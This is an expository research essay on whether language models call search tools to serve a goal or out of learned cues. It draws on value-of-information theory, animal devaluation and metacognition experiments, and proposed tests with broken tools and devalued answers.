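Decision theory has a rule for when it makes sense to gather information. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, apply it to tool calls and cite work by Howard from 1966. The rule compares the best answer available now with the answers that might be available after a search:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid r]\Big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;>\; C$$

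Here *a* is a possible answer, *U*(*a*) is its value, *r* is a possible search result and *C* is the cost of searching, in the same units as *U*. The first term is the average value of the best answer given each result, weighted by how likely that result is. The left-hand side is the value of information, and a search is worthwhile if this exceeds *C*.

Suppose a wrong answer is worth nothing, a right answer is worth 1 unless stated otherwise, and a search costs 0.1.

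| Situation | Expected value without searching | Expected value after searching | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right 60% of the time alone and 90% with search results | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Same model, but it knows that the tool is broken | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Same model and a working tool, but a right answer is worth only 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| The model is right 97% of the time alone and 98% with search results | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.09 |

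The knowledge gap is equally large in the first three rows, but searching is worthwhile only in the first. A model that responds only to the gap would search in all three.

The value of information is estimated before the search, unlike search utility. If there is a 20% chance that Paris has a new mayor and a search would certainly reveal it, the search has an expected value of 0.2. This exceeds the 0.1 penalty for searching, so the model should search.

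An ideal reasoner can ignore a misleading result, so a search never has negative value for it, apart from the resources it uses. But more information can make a real model's answer worse. Liu and colleagues examined 15,782 tool calls by Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that processes images as well as text, and asked it for its best answer immediately before and after each call. The tools did tasks such as reading text in an image or locating objects, not searching the web. A call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. The rest had no such immediate effect, though some may have helped later. The first term of the rule therefore has to reflect what the real model would do with the result, not what an ideal reasoner would do.

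The rule also accounts for the stakes, which a confidence threshold ignores. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides when an AI agent should ask its user a question. The program has the model estimate how likely each possible user intent is, predict the answers to a candidate question and re-estimate the probabilities after each answer. The agent asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. In one test, correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing a disease earned 10. If a question raised accuracy from 60% to 90% and asking it deducted half a point, it would be worth asking about the disease, where it gains 3 points, but not about the animal, where it gains 0.3. A confidence threshold would treat the two cases alike. The program matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions,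 but it made the calculation outside the model, so the result doesn't show that a model weighs stakes this way by itself.

A system can also approximate the rule without representing a goal. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the text of earlier runs to predict which calls would turn a wrong answer into a right one. It blocked more than half of the calls while roughly preserving accuracy. The classifier detects features of the text that tend to accompany useful calls, without having a goal of answering correctly, and a language model could learn to do the same. The rule can therefore be used to judge whether a search is sensible, but not what caused it, which is the subject of the three conditions.

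### From selective searching to instrumental reasoning

Someone who sees a model search mostly when it lacks the answer may conclude that it searches in order to find the answer. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The model searches more often on questions it cannot answer, even when their wording matches that of questions it can answer.
2. Some internal state that varies with the model's knowledge therefore affects whether it searches.
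3. This state represents that the model lacks the answer.
4. The model also represents that a search could supply the answer.
5. It searches because of these two representations and its goal of answering correctly.

Even when two questions are worded alike, one may contain a rarer name, and the model may have learned to search when it sees rare names. A question about an obscure village, for example, contains a rarer name than one about a capital city. In the proposed experiment with invented treaties, researchers would avoid this problem by choosing at random which facts to teach the model, so no feature of the questions would systematically separate known from unknown facts.

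If the model then searches less when asked about the facts it has learned, something inside it must have changed, because the questions are the same. This result is still compatible with the view that the model searches in response to cues, since an internal cue would produce the same change.

The claim that this state represents a lack of knowledge is more disputable. A wide spread of next-token probabilities is a by-product of computing an answer, and it may simply trigger a search, much as a bending metal strip makes a thermostat switch on the heating. One reply is that a state counts as representing ignorance if the model uses it in several appropriate ways. The same state might also make the model hedge when it has no search tool, decline when a wrong answer would be dangerous, and ask the user when only the user would know. A trigger that training had linked only to searching wouldn't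 have these other effects. But even this broader use would concern only what the model knows, not what the search tool can do.

Selective searching gives the least support to the premise that the model represents the tool's usefulness, because training can link uncertainty to searching whether or not the model represents why searching helps. One argument for the premise is that models describe search tools accurately and write queries that suit them. For example, the query "gold price New Delhi 18 November 2025" seems to anticipate the wording of a market report, which suggests that the model has information about what web pages contain. However, the model may have learned to write good queries as part of the same response to uncertainty, and its knowledge of search tools may not affect whether it calls one.

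The premise about causes needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers have to change the goal or the tool's usefulness while keeping the model's uncertainty the same, then see whether the model stops searching. The model's own explanation can't establish the premise, because the model may write its reasoning after something else has determined whether it will search.

Simplicity gives some reason to think that a model which searches sensibly in thousands of different situations is reasoning instrumentally rather than responding to wording cues. It would need a great many separate cues, whereas one general ability to work out what will help would cover every situation. The argument is much weaker against an internal cue, because "search when uncertain" is a single rule that also covers most situations, and it is simpler than representing a goal, a tool and the relation between them.

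### Spoiled rewards and broken links

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food, or because earlier rewards have trained it to press when it sees the lever. As long as pressing still produces food and the rat still wants it, both explanations predict the same behavior.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave the rats a drug that made them ill after eating the pellets, until the rats rejected the pellets. Other rats also ate the pellets and became ill, but at separate times. After this procedure, now called outcome devaluation, researchers test whether an animal still presses the lever when pressing delivers no food. If pellets arrived during the test, the animal could learn that pressing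 now leads to something unpleasant, so even a habit would fade.

Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less, which suggests that how much they valued the food affected the action. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of how animals and machines predict the future, reports that rats tend to stop pressing for devalued food after moderate training but often continue after extensive training. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite conflicting evidence on the effect of long training, so a language model won't necessarily search more habitually the longer developers reward it for searching.

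Passing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal works out the consequences of its action at the time. Carvalho and colleagues explain why with a distinction from reinforcement learning. The value of an action can be written as

$$V(\text{action}) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{action})\; U(o)$$

where *o* is a possible outcome, *P* is its probability given the action and *U* is its value. A pure habit stores only the total, and this stays the same when the outcome loses its value. A planner works out both parts afresh. An intermediate kind of learner stores predictions of where an action leads, *P*, and combines them with the current values, *U*. It will stop when the outcome becomes worthless, but it will carry on if the outcome is still valuable and the action no longer leads there.

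A 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, described in the review, separated these possibilities in people. Participants learned that one starting point led through a middle stage to 10 dollars and another led through a different middle stage to 1 dollar. Some then learned, starting from the middle stages, that the two payments had swapped. Others learned that the payments were the same but that each middle stage now led to the other payment. Both changes made the starting point that used to earn 1 dollar the better choice. People adapted to both, but significantly better when the payments had changed than when the routes had. This suggests that they combined planning with stored predictions.

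A language model might have a stored prediction too, for example that searching for a price returns the right one. If the user no longer needed the price, the model would stop searching. If the user still needed it but the search tool no longer covered prices, the model would search anyway, unless it updated the prediction. It would represent the goal, but its information about the tool would be out of date. Testing for instrumental search therefore requires changing the value of the answer in one condition and what the tool can deliver in another. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) lists both changes among the three classic tests that separate habits from planning. The third test changes how likely an action is to earn a reward, which for a search tool would mean making it less reliable without breaking it completely.

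### Looking before choosing

Another set of experiments is closer to searching the web than lever pressing, which involves no gap in knowledge. In *Do apes and children know what they have seen?*, Call and Carpenter (2001) hid food or stickers in one of two or three tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children choose a tube. The subjects saw which tube the reward went into only some of the time. They could look into the tubes before choosing, but nobody prompted them to. Most looked more often when they had not seen where the reward went.

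This is gap-sensitive searching, and it has attracted the same dispute over simpler explanations. On the simpler account, an ape that saw the food go into a tube tends strongly to reach for that tube, while one that didn't may look around as animals generally do when nothing attracts them to a particular place. The ape need not know that it is ignorant. Gong and colleagues found a standing tendency to call tools, and a language model could work in a similar way to the ape if a strongly favored answer suppressed that tendency.

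Results from other species don't settle the question. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) discriminate between knowing and not knowing* (Hampton, Zivin and Murray, 2004) reports that rhesus monkeys also looked more often when they needed to, but only after much experience with the task, so the looking may have been a learned response. In similar tests, capuchin monkeys looked whether or not they knew where the food was, and dogs and rats did not look at all. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton) considers whether each of four classes of mechanism is enough to explain such behavior. *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys* (Basile, Schroeder and colleagues, 2014) compares seven explanations for how monkeys behave when they seem to be judging their own memory.

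One especially relevant variation changes the reward rather than the animal's knowledge. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, tested 26 gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Even when the apes had seen where the food went, and so could choose very accurately, they were more likely to check the tube if more was at stake. This fits the value-of-information rule, because avoiding a rare mistake is worth more when the reward is larger. The result is harder to explain if apes check only because they feel no urge to reach, since better food should, if anything, make them reach sooner. That explanation could still hold if apes learn to hesitate around prized food.

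The other variation makes looking useless. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don't Know Something?*, monkeys that had not seen where food went rarely approached the center of a cylinder if it had no opening there. Looking there could not have shown them where the food was. A monkey that looked simply because it was uncertain should have approached anyway, but a monkey that had learned to approach visible openings would also have stayed away. Making an action useless often removes a visible cue too, and the same problem arises in tests of search tools.

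### What each hypothesis predicts

Researchers can adapt these tests to a language model by changing one thing at a time and counting how often the model searches. In the table, the model starts with a question it cannot answer, a working search tool and a user who wants the right answer.

| Change | If a wording cue triggers the search | If an internal cue triggers the search | If the search is instrumental |
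|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question but keep its meaning | Searching falls if the cue disappears | No change | No change |
| Teach the model the answer and change nothing else | No change | Searching falls | Searching falls, unless the model has another reason to search, such as giving a source |
| Make the tool useless and let the model know | No change | No change | Searching stops |
| Make the answer unimportant and let the model know | No change | No change | Searching falls |

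Teaching the model the answer distinguishes wording cues from the other two hypotheses, but it doesn't distinguish those two, internal cues and instrumental search, from each other. Only the changes to the tool and to the answer's importance can do that, because they don't alter the model's uncertainty about the answer.

Deleting "latest" from a question can change what it asks, so it is better to express recency indirectly. For example, "Who won the football World Cup after the one in Qatar?" contains no year and no word such as "latest", but a model whose training ended in 2025 has good reason to look up the answer.

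When researchers make the tool useless, the test works only if the model believes that the tool is useless. If the tool works with probability *q* in the earlier example, a search gains 0.3*q* on average and costs 0.1, so searching is worthwhile when *q* is above one third. A message that the tool "may be down" could easily leave the model's estimate of *q* above that. A search can be reasonable even at a lower *q* if the model expects more questions. With ten questions and a 10% chance that the tool works, one test search costs 0.1 but gains 0.21 on average, assuming that the model uses the tool for all ten if it works and gives up if it doesn't. A single attempt in a long conversation is therefore weak evidence of a cue response. It is safer to give each question its own conversation and state plainly that the tool cannot return anything relevant.

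Importance is harder to manipulate because models usually treat a question as a request for a correct answer. A user could say that the text is a placeholder for testing a page layout and that nobody will read it. An instrumental searcher that accepts this goal should then stop searching. A model that keeps searching may be following a habit, or it may have a standing goal of never stating anything false. Asking for an openly fictional answer would help distinguish the two, because a false statement would no longer conflict with that goal.

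All of these tests should count only the first call. Once results have come back, an empty page is itself a cue that may stop further searching, just as a rat would learn to stop pressing a lever that no longer delivered pellets. Small samples will also make the results less precise. With 200 separate questions in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two search rates can be as large as 5 percentage points. It can reach 7 when researchers compare two such differences, for instance to see whether breaking the tool affects two models differently.

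Actual results will probably fall between the columns. If breaking the tool cuts a model's search rate from 80% to 30%, most of the original searches depended on information about the tool. The remaining searches may be cue responses, or the model may have missed or doubted the message. Repeating the test with a clearer message and asking the model afterwards whether the tool worked would help distinguish between these explanations.

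### Could a model learn to obey "the tool is broken"?

A model that stops searching after reading that the tool is broken may be responding to "broken" as a learned cue. Its training text contains many passages in which people stop using broken things, and developers may have rewarded it for not calling tools that fail. The model could have learned to search when uncertain and not to search when told of a fault, without ever combining a goal with information about the tool.

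In *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss a similar problem in studies that describe language models as anxious or depressed. A model that reads a story about a traumatic event and then scores high on an anxiety questionnaire may only be continuing the text as its training data would suggest. They propose that, before running an experiment, researchers ask models from other developers to predict the result. For one published study of GPT-4, three such models correctly predicted that a traumatic story would raise the anxiety score and a relaxation text would then lower it. The study therefore couldn't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text.

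Other models would surely predict that an assistant stops using a search tool when a user says the tool is broken, so by this standard the simplest version of the test tells us little. But a predictable response may still be more than a continuation of the text. An instrumental searcher would certainly stop too, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that a model with the process in question would give the same answers.

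More informative tests give the model the same information before questions that call for different actions. Researchers could tell the model that its search index contains nothing published after 2023, then ask it some questions about 2026 and some about obscure events in 1950, none of which it can answer from memory. A model that searches instrumentally should search for the 1950 events but not the 2026 ones. A model that responds to any warning about the tool would search less for both, and a model that responds to recent dates would search for the 2026 events but not the 1950 ones. Because the warning is identical in every conversation, it cannot produce the right pattern by itself.

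A second variation includes a word such as "broken" even though searching still makes sense, as in a note that the tool was broken yesterday but engineers repaired it this morning. A third offers the model two tools with invented names, one for shipping records and one for weather records, and later swaps their descriptions. A model that uses the descriptions should then switch which tool it calls for each kind of record.

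A test can also change how useful the tool is without telling the model. For example, the tool might return irrelevant pages for every question on one subject before the model gets a question on a different subject. If the model has inferred that the tool does not work, it should be less likely to call the tool even once on the new subject. If it has learned only that the tool has nothing on the first subject, it should still try, which would also be reasonable. Returning the same irrelevant page for every query would make it much more natural to infer that the tool does not work.

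A model could pass all these tests because training taught it to compare the question with what the tool can reach. Whether this is instrumental reasoning or just a more complicated cue response is partly a matter of definition. People also learn not to use broken tools, and we don't conclude from this that they never act for reasons. The important question is whether the model combines information about the goal and the tool in cases unlike those it learned from. A model with only a long list of separate cue responses would fail somewhere as researchers added new tools and new reasons why a tool would be useless. If the model didn't fail, a general representation of whether the tool will help would be a much more plausible explanation than such a list.

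Looking inside the model can strengthen that conclusion. Researchers could use tools unrelated to search to find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes useful tools from useless ones. They could then alter activations along that direction while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the model stopped searching on questions it was still uncertain about, but still described those questions correctly, its representation of the tool's usefulness would be a likely cause of its searches. If it also stopped making all other tool calls, the researchers would probably have found only a direction that controls tool use in general.

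### A proposed devaluation test for agents

Schulz and Scheuber also propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents, which they have not run. It is meant to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior in people: weak knowledge of which action brings which outcome, and habits that have grown too strong. The design would also suit an agent that learns to search.

Researchers would reward an agent for certain responses to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make the outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by no longer rewarding the outcome in an extra, unannounced round of training. The final test would give no feedback. If habit makes an agent keep responding for the worthless outcome, only the copy trained at length should do so, and it should still be able to say which response earned which outcome. If weak knowledge of outcomes is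 the cause, both copies should keep responding, and both should do badly when asked what each response earned.

Schulz and Scheuber warn that behavior on such simple tasks can have many explanations, so the experiment relies mainly on switching off the pathway from the cue to the response inside the network. If habit caused the behavior, the agent should then become sensitive to the outcome's value again. This test requires researchers to identify separate components for habits and goals, which may not be possible in a large language model. A modest version for search would be to find the components that make a search more likely when the question contains a date, switch them off, and see whether the model still searches when it needs recent information.

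The design includes another control, a "told copy", which is the model before training with a description of the training history in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the result may come from reading about the training rather than undergoing it. Researchers must first check that the told copy can use such a description. In a search experiment, if the trained agent kept searching with a useless tool while its told copy stopped, that would be good evidence that the rewards had created a habit. The control is less helpful if both stop, because both could be reasoning about the tool or following the same association from earlier training.

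### Questions in a game of Battleship

Some experiments on other tasks already show how well models' actions fit their goals. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapts the board game Battleship, in which a player looks for ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. On each turn, the player can shoot at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the whole board. Each game allows at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

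The value of a question depends on how many possible boards it would rule out. If *p* is the share of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, for which the true answer is yes, and the partner gives a wrong answer with probability ε, the expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

where *H*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) = −*x* log<sub>2</sub> *x* − (1 − *x*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. With ε at 0.1, a question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no gains 0.53 bits. If *p* is 0.9, it gains 0.21 bits, and if the player could already work out the answer, it gains nothing.

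Llama-4-Scout, a comparatively weak model, asked questions with no expected gain 18.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. GPT-5 and human players rarely did. A model that asks questions instrumentally should not use its limited questions on answers it already has, but it first has to notice that it has them. In a separate test with the whole board visible, GPT-4o answered only 73% of simple yes-or-no questions correctly and Llama-4-Scout 68%, so their wasted questions may reflect poor reasoning about the board rather than a lack of purpose in asking.

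The number of questions is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 and the human players asked about 8 per game, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. The higher counts don't by themselves show over-asking, because the game didn't penalize questions within the limit. Under the value-of-information rule, a player who reasons well should keep asking as long as the answers might improve a shot. Among the human pairs, those who asked more questions generally played better. GPT-5 and the humans seem to have stopped early because they had enough information, to save effort, or because they overlooked the benefit of further questions. The weaker models' mistake was probably asking everything at once, before their shots had shown which questions would be most useful.

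Grand and colleagues then helped the weaker models with programs that did the calculations. When a program chose the most informative of several proposed questions, the models almost stopped asking useless ones, but their targeting score rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they evidently couldn't turn good answers into good shots. The score rose much more when programs also chose the shots and decided when to ask. The ask-or-shoot program estimated the best chance of a hit now and after a question, and asked if 0.95 times the later chance was higher than the current one. For example, if the current chance was 50%, it would ask if a question would raise it to 60%, but shoot if a question would raise it only to 52%. With all three programs, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above GPT-5's 0.72.

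GPT-5 gained little from the programs that chose questions and shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use effective strategies. Its questions were informative and it spread them over the game, as one would expect from instrumental asking. But the experiment did not test what GPT-5 does when questions are useless, for instance when its partner answers at random. If it kept asking such a partner carefully chosen questions, its skill at choosing them would not show that it asks them to get the answers.

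### Useless keys and unreliable tools

Another experiment does make an action useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, move through a grid to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid as text. In one version, it had to collect a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way. In another, there was a key but no door.

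The model collected the key in every run when it was needed and in 17% of runs when it was useless. A drop this large would be expected if the model usually collected the key to open the door, whereas a pure response to the sight of a key would have produced similar rates in both versions. The 17% shows that the key itself still somewhat attracted the model, and Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. They also report that 75% of the model's mistaken moves in the version with the useless key went toward the key, but only about 3% of its moves were mistaken, so the attraction was weak.

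A third version offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, more than the 50% expected with no preference. The route with the key was no longer than the other, so this result shows a bias toward keys but not that the model would give up the goal to get one. The model reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matched grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs, a difference this small could be chance.

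This is close to testing a search tool that can't help. However, the model could have learned to collect a key whenever it sees a door, without representing that the door blocks its way. A grid with a door beside the route instead of across it would separate the two explanations, just as a question about 1950 separates the presence of a warning about the search index from the warning's relevance.

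To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations before it reasoned. A probe with an extra layer, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe, identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one, so some mistakes may have been sensible steps based on an inaccurate map. But in open areas, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so random moves would also fit the reconstructed map fairly often.

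Evidence that the model used this map is weaker. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. Changing a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probe could read the map. The model contained information about its goal and surroundings, but the experiment did not establish that the representation found by the probe guided its moves.

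Evidence on whether models take a tool's reliability into account is also mixed. In another test, Liu and colleagues showed a model an image of an object and told it that a detection tool had not found that object. The model's probability of saying that the object was visible fell to 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the report was accurate. Instructing the model to distrust tool reports that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 0.46, so the model still gave the false report too much weight. The test did not examine whether a model chooses to call a tool, only how it uses the result. But a model that overrates tool reports might also keep calling a tool after a warning that it is unreliable, even if every call is instrumental.

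Some experiments described earlier nearly match rows of the prediction table. *Knowledgeless Language Models* changed what models could recall, though not one fact at a time. *LiveBrowseComp* made a search tool useless but did not tell the models, so before their first call they had no reason not to search. Sun and colleagues changed the stated cost of a call but not what it could achieve. The best models that Zeng and colleagues tested usually ignored irrelevant tools, which fits instrumental tool use but also a simpler habit of matching a tool's description to the subject of the request. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by offering a search tool whose description fits the question but whose index ends a year too early.
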